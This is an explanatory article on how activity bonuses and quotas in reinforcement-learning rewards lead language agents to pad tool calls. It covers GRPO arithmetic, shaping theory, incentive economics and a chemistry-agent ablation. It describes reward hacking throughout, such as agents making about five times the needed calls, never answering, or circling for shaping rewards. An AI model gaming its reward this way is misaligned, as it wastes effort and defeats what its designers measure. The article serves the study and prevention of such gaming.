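# Activity quotas and padding in trained AI agents

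## What activity requirements are and what counts as padding

An activity requirement is a rule in the training or evaluation of an AI agent that gives credit for taking an action, or for how often the agent takes it, regardless of what the action achieves. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a chemistry agent under such a rule. The rule rewarded the agent for making the tool calls on a reference list and did not penalize it for making others. The agent came to call tools about 18 times per question, while the reference list held about three calls, and in 97% of its attempts it used up its call budget without giving an answer.

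Rules of this kind have also taught agents skills that they would otherwise have dropped, which is why designers keep using them.

### How a language agent learns from reward

A language agent is a language model that works in steps. It writes some reasoning, sends a request to outside software, reads the result, and repeats this until it answers or hits a limit. The request is called a tool call, and the software may be a search engine, a calculator or a program that crops images. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the answer or cut-off. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing its next action. In a language agent, the policy is the model itself, so training the policy means changing the model.

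In reinforcement learning, the agent produces many rollouts, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. For example, it might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Many of the agents discussed here learned by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent attempts the same question several times, and GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group:

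$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r* is a rollout's reward, *G* is the number of rollouts in the group, and *A* is the "advantage", which sets how strongly the update makes that rollout more or less likely. In the basic version, every word of a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless search in a successful rollout as much as it reinforces the search that found the answer.

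Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small bonus as much effect as a larger one. If four rollouts all answer correctly and two of them earn an extra 0.1 for calling a tool, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the tool users and −1 for the others. With a bonus of 0.01, the advantages are still +1 and −1. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows that the size of the bonus almost cancels out in groups where every response gives the same answer. A very small bonus can therefore become the whole training signal on questions the agent already gets right. In a group that mixes right and wrong answers, correctness dominates and the bonus changes the advantages only slightly.

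### The forms an activity requirement takes

A participation bonus rewards an agent once for taking an action, however often it repeats the action. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, taught models to use a search engine by giving 0.5 to any rollout with at least one search and nothing to a rollout with none. They ignored whether the answer was right in that stage of training, then removed the bonus in the next stage and rewarded answers instead. A designer can also penalize an agent for not acting. *RetroAgent* (2026), a system that plans chemical syntheses, gives a failed attempt −1.0 and an attempt without a single valid tool call −1.5, though the stated target of the larger penalty is malformed output.

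A gated bonus rewards activity only if the final answer is correct. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that can zoom into parts of an image. Its reward is the sum of an accuracy reward, a format reward and a tool bonus, but the tool bonus counts only when the accuracy reward is above zero. A gate is weaker when its test of correctness is lenient. The search agent in *SIGHT* (2026) receives 0.1 for searching if its answer shares any words with the reference answer, so even a mostly wrong answer can earn the bonus.

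A per-action bonus grows with each action. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) raises a rollout's answer reward by 0.5% for each tool call, up to 15% at thirty calls. It multiplies the bonus by the answer reward because an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searching. A rollout that earns no answer reward therefore gets no bonus, but a correct answer after thirty calls still earns 15% more than the same answer after none, whether or not the calls helped. The training method normalises rewards within a group, much as GRPO does, so when all sixteen rollouts for an easy question are fully correct, the number of calls may be the only difference left to rank them by. A separate penalty for repeated content works in the opposite direction.

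A quota is an activity requirement that gives credit once activity reaches a threshold, which can be a minimum count or rate. The threshold can apply across several rollouts instead of to a single one. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the use of visual tools only while the share of rollouts that use them on a given question is below a set floor. *SearchArt* (2026) penalises very short search runs steeply, then raises the reward linearly until the run reaches a minimum workable length. *Harness-1* (2026) gives a bonus for using different tools, with a target of six. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) specifies the tools a task requires and rewards the agent for using them.

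Coverage scores can also reward activity, though less obviously. A coverage score measures recall, the share of needed actions that appear in the rollout, and ignores all other actions. If a question needs three calls and the agent makes eighteen, including the right three, recall is 1. Precision, the share of calls that were needed, is 3/18, or about 0.17, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.29. An extra call can raise recall but never lower it, while F1 falls if the extra call was not needed.

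Most published recipes start from an outcome reward and treat activity as a supplement. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) compares the rewards of three well-known search-training methods. One rewards only the outcome, R1-Searcher adds a bonus for searching, and the third gives partial credit for reasoning and tool-use steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists nine reward functions, two of which reward searching more. One of those two gives credit for every retry, but less each time. For agents that work with images, *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) treats the gated bonus from DeepEyes and a curiosity bonus as the representative designs. Strict quotas, which give no credit below a minimum and full credit once the agent reaches it, are much harder to find than bonuses. SearchArt comes close, but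 its reward increases gradually.

### Why designers pay for activity

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly when it looks at the whole image, but only 40% when it crops first, because it tends to crop the wrong spot. If the reward depends only on the final answer, rollouts with a crop score below their group's average more often than those without one, so training makes cropping rarer. Once no rollout in a group contains a crop, GRPO can't compare cropping with not cropping, and the model stops practising a skill that might eventually have raised its accuracy to 80%.

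Su and colleagues call this a "learning trap" and add that many training questions can be answered without the tool, so the model loses little by avoiding it. Without a bonus, their model's use of visual tools fell from about 55% of rollouts to none in 240 training steps. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to inspect video, tool use fell even faster, from 2.5 calls per rollout to zero by the seventh step.

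In the example above, an unconditional bonus has to exceed 0.2 before cropping has a higher expected reward than not cropping. A gated bonus has to exceed 0.5, because the model receives it only in the 40% of cases where a crop leads to a right answer. Gating discourages useless activity, but it also weakens the incentive most when the model is worst at using the tool. A bonus of 0.1, a common size, would not be enough to favor cropping here.

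Nong and colleagues have a different reason for requiring activity. Their agent's search engine can miss the right page when the query and the page use different names for the same person. The agent then has to reword its query repeatedly to find the page, and rewarding only the answer does little to encourage persistence in successful rollouts.

The case for rewarding tool use rests on two assumptions, and each can fail. The first is that the agent would otherwise stop using tools. But *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that training a seven-billion-parameter model on the outcome alone raised its tool-calling turns from 2.2 to 6.8 per question. The second is that the agent will get better with practice. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a bonus given regardless of outcome raised an agent's use of spreadsheet tools from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but its accuracy on new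 tasks did not change. The calls ran without errors but did the wrong thing. For example, none of 23 attempts at one find-and-replace operation had the intended effect. Rewards can't reinforce successful use of a tool if the agent never succeeds with it.

According to *ToolVision* (2026), rewards based only on outcomes suppress tool exploration, while bonuses given regardless of the question encourage operations that are valid but ineffective.

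### What counts as padding

Padding consists of actions that raise the credited count and could be removed without making the result worse. Actions that earn no credit may be wasteful, but they are not padding, and neither are credited actions that the result depends on.

If an agent runs the same search twice, either copy can be removed but not both, so a removal test for padding has to find the smallest set of actions that would have done the job. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because a search that found nothing can always be deleted from a finished rollout without changing the answer, even though the agent could not have known in advance that it would find nothing. A fair test compares policies over many attempts, checking whether an agent that skipped this kind of action in similar situations would do as well on average.

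By this test, genuine exploration is not padding. An agent that searches for a company's old name, then its abbreviation, then its founder will make several useless searches in any given rollout, but a policy that never tried them would miss answers. Clumsy behavior early in training also shouldn't be dismissed too soon, because it can look like padding and still develop into a skill. Zheng and colleagues saw their model zoom often and badly at the start of training, and later zoom less and more accurately.

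It also doesn't count useful double-checking as padding. A check that confirms the answer changes nothing in that rollout, but it is useful because it could have come out differently. Dariani and colleagues describe an agent that called a tool with a misspelt argument, read the error message and made the call again with the spelling fixed. A crude counter would record the second call as a repeat. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that when a reward calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, an agent can rerun the same test command several times and mislead the model that grades it. The two cases differ in whether anything changed, or could have changed, between the runs.

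Overuse that isn't directly rewarded is harder to separate from padding, because the extra actions may well fail the removal test. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, for example, tool calls increased under an outcome reward. One plausible mechanism is that GRPO spreads credit evenly, so it reinforces unnecessary calls along with useful ones whenever the answer is right. An experiment that attributes excess calls to a bonus therefore needs a comparison agent trained the same way without the bonus, since only the difference between the two agents is due to the bonus.

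Padding is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The closest term in the literature is probably "tool-call hacking", which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses for reward hacking by agents that gather information through outside tools.

### How to measure it

The simplest measure compares the number of calls with a reference count. Some datasets, such as the chemistry benchmark, supply a worked solution for every question. Where none exists, *SAAS* (2026) uses the fewest searches in any correct rollout for the same question. This takes little extra work, but one lucky guess can make the reference count too low, and a question that the agent never gets right has no reference count.

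Measuring the share of repeated calls requires no reference, only a definition of a repeat. Dariani and colleagues count any second use of the same tool, which would include a legitimate call on a different molecule. The search survey describes a looser measure that also counts queries with similar meanings. Counting only exact repeats would not penalize honest rewording, but an agent could evade this measure by changing a word each time.

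The share of rollouts that never give an answer shows when activity has kept agents from completing the task, but it doesn't detect moderate padding by agents that still finish.

The measure closest to the definition is how much the answer changes when an action or its result is removed. Removing the action tests whether the agent needed it, while blanking out the tool's output tests whether the answer used it. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) applied a broad version of this test to agents that query a database of linked facts, giving them 500 questions and sixteen tries at each, with and without tools. For an agent trained on one step-by-step reward, access to the tools lowered the share of questions it solved at least once by 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under another reward, the tools raised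 that share by 14.2 points. The first agent still made tool calls, which the paper describes as decorative.

Tool calls can correct some answers and make others wrong, leaving an average effect near zero. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) therefore counts the gains and harms separately, compared with the answers the model gives without tools. Both increased when the experimenters added a gated bonus of 0.1 for cropping and zooming.

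## What incentive theory and early reinforcement learning predict

An agent that maximises its reward pads whenever the extra actions earn more reward than they lose. How often that happens depends on the reward design, and simple arithmetic gives definite predictions for quotas, per-action bonuses and gated bonuses.

### When a quota makes padding pay

Suppose a task needs *n* calls, each call costs the agent *c*, and a bonus *B* goes to any rollout with at least *q* calls. An agent that has finished its work after *n* calls has to make *q* − *n* empty ones to collect the bonus. It gains by doing so if

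$$c\,(q-n) < B.$$

If each call carries a penalty, a very demanding quota can cause less padding than a modest one. Suppose a task needs 2 calls, each call carries a penalty of 0.05, and meeting the quota earns a bonus of 0.3. With a quota of 5, the agent makes three empty calls, which incur a penalty of 0.15, so it gains a net 0.15 by padding. With a quota of 9, it would need seven empty calls, and their penalty of 0.35 would exceed the bonus, so it stops at 2.

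At these prices the bonus covers up to six empty calls, and the effect across a whole set of tasks looks like this:

| Calls the task needs | Calls made with a quota of 5 | Calls made with a quota of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 or 9 (a tie) |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Call counts bunch at the quota and leave a gap just below it, while tasks that need more calls than the quota are unaffected. A real agent is less precise, so the spike would be blurred, but the prediction is still easy to test. If the quota is moved from 5 to 7, a spike caused by the quota should move to 7, while one that reflects what the tasks need should stay at 5.

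The inequality does not determine which calls fill the quota. An agent that needs three more calls to qualify does best by making the three that count and take the least effort, and repeating a query usually takes less effort than choosing a good new one.

A participation bonus is a quota of 1, so it can cause at most one empty call per rollout, and only on tasks that need no call. With a per-action bonus, the agent keeps making calls until it reaches a cap if the bonus for one more call is larger than what the agent loses by making it. If the bonus is smaller, the agent never pads. With Nong and colleagues' bonus, ignoring their penalty for repeated content, correct rollouts should cluster at the cap of thirty calls if the agent loses less than 0.5% of the answer reward per call.

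Gating lowers the expected value of the bonus to *pB*, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. With the quota of 5, an agent that answers correctly 40% of the time expects to gain 0.12 from the bonus but loses 0.15 by padding, so it doesn't pad. It starts to pad once *p* is above 0.5. A gated quota should therefore cause most of its padding on easy questions, where extra calls are also least likely to help.

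All of this depends on *c*, the expected reward an agent loses for each extra call, and many training recipes don't penalize calls at all. Even then, extra calls can reduce the expected reward by filling up the model's context or using up its turns. If a correct answer earns 1 and each extra call lowers the chance of a correct answer by two percentage points, *c* is 0.02. If extra calls are neither harmful nor penalized, padding increases the expected reward under any quota that the agent can reach. The agent then also has no reason to stop at the threshold, so a missing spike would not show that it isn't padding.

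### Bonuses that an agent can collect forever

Early reinforcement-learning researchers met a more extreme version of the problem, in which the agent could repeat a rewarded action without limit. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards: a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, with γ slightly below 1. A bonus *b* at every step, collected forever, is worth

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

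With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step adds up to 2 if the agent collects it forever. This is twice the final reward of 1 for finishing the task, so the agent does better by never finishing.

It could of course do some of each. If it collects the bonus for *k* steps and then finishes for a final reward *R*, its total is

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k\left(R - \frac{b}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

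When the endless bonus is worth more than *R*, the bracket is negative, and every delay shrinks the loss. In the example, finishing after 10 steps is worth about 1.10 and finishing after 100 steps about 1.63. The agent should finish as soon as it can if the endless bonus is worth less than *R*, which at this discount factor means a bonus below 0.01 per step.

Language agents normally have a limit on calls, and their training often doesn't discount later rewards. With a limit of thirty calls, a bonus of 0.02 per call adds up to at most 0.6, less than the 1 for a correct answer. But an agent can make all thirty calls and then answer, for a total of 1.6. This predicts that agents will answer at the last possible moment and that some will misjudge the limit and never answer. The chemistry agent that Dariani and colleagues trained did run out of calls in nearly all its attempts, but it was rewarded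 for covering a list of needed calls, not for every call, so this arithmetic can't fully explain the result. Summing the scores of individual reasoning steps creates a similar incentive to add steps.

The best-known early case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent was very unlikely to reach a distant goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping, which means adding smaller rewards along the way. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, receiving rewards while it headed towards the goal and no penalty while it headed away.

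Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) simplify the bicycle example to a short row of positions. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. Each round trip therefore earns 1, and without discounting, enough round trips earn more than any reward for reaching the goal.

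The bicycle example is usually paired with one about a soccer robot. In the version in Parr's course slides, *Shaping* (2024), the robot scores too rarely to learn from goals alone, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. Parr presents this as a teaching example and gives no measurements, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

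In the video game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish a boat race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

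DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. That description doesn't quite fit OpenAI's account, in which the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so the targets had little outcome reward to outweigh. The bicycle example is a closer parallel to a language agent with an activity bonus, because its designers did reward reaching the goal, but the extra reward outweighed it.

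Designers of physical robots still have to guard against this. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) describes a humanoid robot learning to kick a ball in several directions. The robot receives a reward at every step for staying upright. The developers keep that reward at a tenth of its usual size until the robot touches the ball, because otherwise it could do well by standing still.

### Rewards that cannot change the best policy

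Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their answer uses a potential, which is a number Φ(*s*) that the designer assigns to every state *s* the agent can be in. It might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

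The theorem states that extra reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, and that any other form of extra reward changes the best policy in some tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task.

The proof comes down to a cancellation. Over a run of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

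$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the task, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. This term depends on the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that this holds for any policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

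In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a bonus of 3 for each step forward and a penalty of 3 for each step back. A round trip now has a total reward of −2, the same as before the bonus. Parr states the condition simply as a requirement that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop sum to zero.

A plain bonus for each action fails that test. If an agent runs a search, returns to where it was and runs the search again, it collects 2*b* and loses none of it by returning. The bonus for the soccer robot's touches fails in the same way.

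A plain activity bonus is not equivalent to potential-based shaping, even for a language agent, whose state includes its whole transcript and so never exactly repeats. One could define the potential as *b* times the number of calls so far, and without discounting, each call would then earn exactly *b*, as it would under a plain bonus. But the potential must be zero at the end, so the agent would lose the whole amount when it answers. Six calls at 0.02 would earn 0.12 along the way and lose 0.12 at the finish. That final deduction removes the reason to pad, and an ordinary activity bonus doesn't include it.

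A potential can speed up learning. Parr and Klassen both note that the ideal potential is the reward the agent can expect from each state onward, because with it the agent knows immediately which states are good. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial estimate of how good each state is. Parr warns that a bad potential can waste the agent's time, but the best policy remains the same. The humanoid robot's developers relied on this when they added a potential for balance. They could give it a large weight without worrying that the robot would learn to balance at the expense of kicking, provided they used the agent's discount factor and set the potential to zero only when an attempt had truly ended.

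The theorem is much less useful to designers who train with GRPO on whole rollouts. All the rollouts in a group start from the same question, so without discounting, and with zero potential at the end, they all receive the same total from the potential. GRPO removes this total when it subtracts the group's mean. Potential-based shaping therefore has no effect here, though it can help methods that assign credit to individual steps. An activity bonus can affect this kind of training only if it changes the rollouts' totals relative to each other, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover such a bonus.

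### How GRPO enlarges a small bonus

The calculations so far compare the size of the bonus with that of the cost or the final reward, but in GRPO the size of the bonus often matters very little. In the earlier example of four correct rollouts, giving two of them a tool bonus of 0.1 led to advantages of +1 and −1. Two right and two wrong answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, receive the same advantages, so the update pushes the agent towards using the tool as hard as it would push it towards the right answer.

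The exact figure depends on how a program computes the standard deviation. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the squared differences by the number of rollouts, which gives exactly 1. The sample formula divides by one less than that number, which gives about 0.87 for a group of four. The size of the bonus makes no difference with either formula.

Training reinforces a rewarded behaviour even more strongly when it is rare. If only one of eight correct rollouts earns the bonus, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, while the other seven get about −0.38 each.

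The bonus has much less effect in groups that mix right and wrong answers. Suppose two of four rollouts are wrong and earn 0, one is right and earns 1, and one is right, uses the tool and earns 1.1. The two correct rollouts get advantages of about 0.90 and 1.09. This gap of 0.19 is roughly a tenth of the gap of 2 in the group where every answer was correct. As the agent improves and more groups become fully correct, the bonus gains influence even if its size stays the same.

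Without a bonus, the agent would learn nothing from such groups. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) notes that a question contributes no GRPO update on a step where all eight rewards are identical.

A participation bonus or a quota stops pushing the agent towards more activity once every rollout in the group qualifies, because they all earn the same bonus. A per-action bonus keeps pushing as long as the rollouts differ in how many calls they make. Four correct rollouts with 3, 4, 5 and 6 calls get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whatever the bonus per call. If the agent shifts towards 6 calls, the next group may contain rollouts with 7 or 8, which then get the highest advantages, and the number of calls keeps rising until a cap or a penalty stops it.

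GRPO also magnifies the penalties for calls, so the inequality for quotas still predicts the direction of training. In the earlier example, a correct rollout with two calls earns 0.90 after penalties. A padded rollout earns 1.05 with a quota of 5 and 0.85 with a quota of 9. In a group split evenly between rollouts with two calls and rollouts that meet the quota, the padded rollouts get an advantage of +1 when the quota is 5 and −1 when it is 9. A designer can't make training favor padding only slightly on questions like these, because the update is just as strong when a padded rollout earns only 0.01 more.

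*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known variant without this division, Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It uses only the reward minus the group's mean. In the example with four correct answers, the tool users then get +0.05 and the others −0.05. In a group split between right and wrong answers, the right ones get +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. The bonus therefore counts for a tenth as much as correctness, in proportion to its size.

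Leave-one-out training (RLOO) compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's apart from a constant factor. MaxRL, one of the variants that *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests, divides by the group's mean reward instead. In a group of four correct answers with a mean reward of 1.05, the rollouts that used tools get an advantage of only +0.048.

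*GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately before combining them. A tool bonus normalised this way could have its full effect even in groups that mix right and wrong answers, unless the designer gives it a lower weight after normalisation.

Liu and colleagues had a different reason for dropping the division, namely that it gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts the weight at

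$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers. This is 2 when half the answers are correct and about 4.6 when 95% are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds a concern about noise. If the rewards in a group are nearly equal and the scoring is imprecise, the division turns accidental differences into advantages of order one. The paper reports better results without the division when a learned model did the scoring, and little difference when the rewards were sparse and exact. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* likewise found little difference on school-level mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model: an accuracy of 0.526 with standard GRPO, and 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs of Dr. GRPO. None of these comparisons tested an activity bonus, so they leave open how much padding the change would prevent.

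Liu and colleagues also found that rollouts can grow longer without an activity bonus, because the original GRPO divides each rollout's update by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.005 per token (a word or part of a word) if it is 200 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer and accuracy doesn't improve, because it also removes this division. Liu and colleagues studied written reasoning, but a failed rollout full of tool calls is also long, so the division should weaken the penalty on useless calls too. This is another reason to compare an agent trained with a bonus against one trained without it.

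### Paying for only part of the job

Padding wastes effort, but an activity bonus can also do damage by drawing effort away from other tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this in economics, where the "agent" is an employee or contractor and the "principal" is whoever pays them. Their agent divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their example is schoolteachers paid by their pupils' test scores, who may neglect curiosity and writing because no test measures them.

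Even a small payment for measured work can draw all effort away from unmeasured work. Suppose a research assistant is content to work ten hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is divided between collecting sources, which the employer counts, and checking them, which the employer can't observe. Unchecked sources are worthless, so the value of the work is the hours of collecting multiplied by the hours of checking. On the fixed wage, the assistant follows instructions and spends five hours on each task, for a value of 25. If the employer adds a small payment for each source, the assistant spends all ten hours collecting to earn the most, and the value falls to zero.

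Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a home-improvement contractor to prove that if unmeasured work is essential and takes the same kind of effort as measured work, the best contract linear in measured performance is a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. They conclude more generally that the case for rewarding an activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure.

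This is not an argument against every activity bonus. The fixed-wage result assumes that an hour on one task is simply an hour lost to the other. Their more general model lets the tasks help or hinder each other. When the principal can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and the agent does some of both, the best payment for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - k\,B_2,$$

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured work, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. If both values are 1 and half a unit is lost, the best payment is 0.5. If a full unit is lost, it is zero. If the measured task makes the other easier, so that half a unit is gained, the best payment rises to 1.5. A bonus for searching makes sense on this account if searching also helps the agent to reason well, and does harm if it uses up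 the turns the agent needs for reading.

The comparison with a trained model is imperfect. A model doesn't get tired, but it has a limited number of turns and tokens to divide between tasks. It also has no equivalent of a willing employee on a fixed wage, because training with a constant reward doesn't change it. The larger difference is that a designer can often measure the result. When a question has a known answer, an outcome reward covers the part of the job that the employer in the example couldn't see, so the distortion should be smaller. A long report has no answer key, so a bonus for the number of citations is more likely to make the model spend less effort checking them.

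Holmstrom and Milgrom mention padding only in a footnote. If an agent wastes resources by manipulating the performance measure, the principal should balance that waste against the genuine work the payment encourages, which usually means paying less, but not zero. They also note that employers who pay by the piece tend to monitor quality closely. Studies of people working to quotas show the effects of not doing so.

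### Whether training finds the padded policy

These models describe what an agent would do if it knew its best option, but a trained agent first has to find that option by chance. Liu and colleagues point out that if a model never produces a correct attempt, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. Likewise, training can't reinforce padding if the agent never pads.

The agent may not even find the padded policy if none of its rollouts meet the quota. Suppose the quota is 5 on the task that needs two calls, and a group of four correct rollouts contains 2, 2, 3 and 4 calls. None earns the bonus, and each extra call lowers the reward, so the rewards are 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. GRPO gives the rollout with four calls the lowest advantage, about −1.5, although it was one call short of the bonus, and training moves the agent away from the quota. If the last two rollouts had made 4 and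 5 calls instead, the one with five would have received an advantage of about +1.5, and training would have started to move the agent towards padding.

Which of these happens depends on the model's habits before training and on luck. If the model makes five calls in 0.5% of its rollouts, a group of eight has about a 4% chance of containing one such rollout. Over a hundred groups the chance rises to 98%, unless earlier updates have made long rollouts even rarer. A per-action bonus that exceeds the penalty for a call doesn't depend on these rare rollouts, because the first extra call already increases the reward. The same is true of a reward that rises gradually towards a minimum number of calls, if it rises faster than the penalties. Both should produce padding more reliably than a strict quota, for the same reason that they are better at getting an agent to try a useful skill.

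The training method can also determine whether an agent learns a behavior that the reward favors. *GDPO* describes tool-calling models trained with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. Models trained with standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, while those trained on the same rewards without GRPO's division by the standard deviation produced it 0% of the time.

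## Experiments that reward search and other text tool calls

If an activity requirement causes padding, then changing only the reward should change the number of calls. Several teams have run experiments of this kind, called reward ablations, on small agents that search for text or call other tools that return text. Most compared rewards that ignore extra calls with rewards that fall when the agent makes them. None of the experiments set a minimum above one call, so they don't test the prediction that call counts will bunch at a quota.

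### A chemistry agent with free extra calls

The largest effect appears in the chemistry experiment by Dariani and colleagues. Their questions need two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average, and later calls often depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent may have to look up a compound's database number and then use that number to get its molecular weight.

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps under each of four rewards. They left out their usual supervised warm-up, in which the model imitates worked solutions, so that it couldn't hide a bad habit that the reward allowed. One reward measured recall, counting a reference call only if both the tool and the arguments matched. The other three used F1.

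| Reward | Calls per question | Calls that reuse a tool | Rollouts with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of tools and arguments | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97% |
| F1 on tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| F1 on tools and arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |
| F1 on tool names, plus credit for reporting the returned values | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% |

The model picked up this habit in training. Beforehand, its precision and recall were both about 86%, which implies roughly 3.2 calls per question. The recall reward raised its recall of the right tools to 98%, but only 20% of its calls were then on the reference list. The untrained model answered 54% of the questions correctly, while the model trained on recall can't have exceeded 3%, because it gave an answer in only 3% of its attempts. Training with F1 on tools and arguments instead raised the share of correct answers to 60%.

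The average of 18.33 calls exceeds the paper's own limit. An attempt could last at most 16 turns with one call per turn, and Dariani and colleagues also give the budget as 16 calls. They don't explain the discrepancy. Their precision and recall imply a lower average. The agent made 98.25% of the 3.15 reference calls, or about 3.09 per question, and if these were 19.70% of all its calls, it made about 15.7 calls per question. That would fit a budget of 16 if nearly every attempt used it up. The higher figure may include calls that the scoring left out, but this is a guess. With either figure, the agent made at least about five times as many calls as the questions needed.

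GRPO can produce this. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a question that needs three calls. The three shorter attempts each include two of the needed calls, and the two longer ones each include all three.

| Calls made | Needed calls included | Recall | Advantage under recall | F1 | Advantage under F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.82 | 0.67 | +0.81 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.82 | 0.67 | +0.81 |
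| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.82 | 0.57 | −0.97 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | +1.22 | 0.67 | +0.81 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | +1.22 | 0.55 | −1.45 |

Under recall, the update reinforces both long attempts equally, although one of them contains five unneeded calls. As long as more calls raise the chance of making the last needed one, training keeps moving the agent towards longer attempts. Under F1, the attempt with eight calls gets the lowest advantage.

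The agent also failed to answer because the recall reward depended only on the calls. It lost nothing by never answering, and each further call was another chance to match the reference list. The reward for F1 on tools and arguments ignored the answer too, but more calls would have lowered the agent's score, so it had a reason to stop. The ablation doesn't include a recall reward combined with a reward for correct answers, which might have produced an agent that used up most of its calls and then answered.

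It is also unclear how much of the extra activity was exact repetition. Half the calls reused a tool, but a call earned credit only if its arguments matched, so some of these were probably new guesses at the arguments. By comparison, the F1 reward on tool names treated the calls as a set, so using the same tool twice neither raised nor lowered the score. The agent trained on it reused tools least, so in this experiment giving no credit for repeats was enough to limit them.

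F1 also reduced overuse that no activity bonus had caused. Before training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a precision of only 37%, which implies about 7.3 calls per question. After training with F1 on tools and arguments, it made about 3.1. The same reward helped a four-billion-parameter model that made too few of the needed calls much less. Its recall rose only from 74% to 77%, compared with 95% when a supervised warm-up came first.

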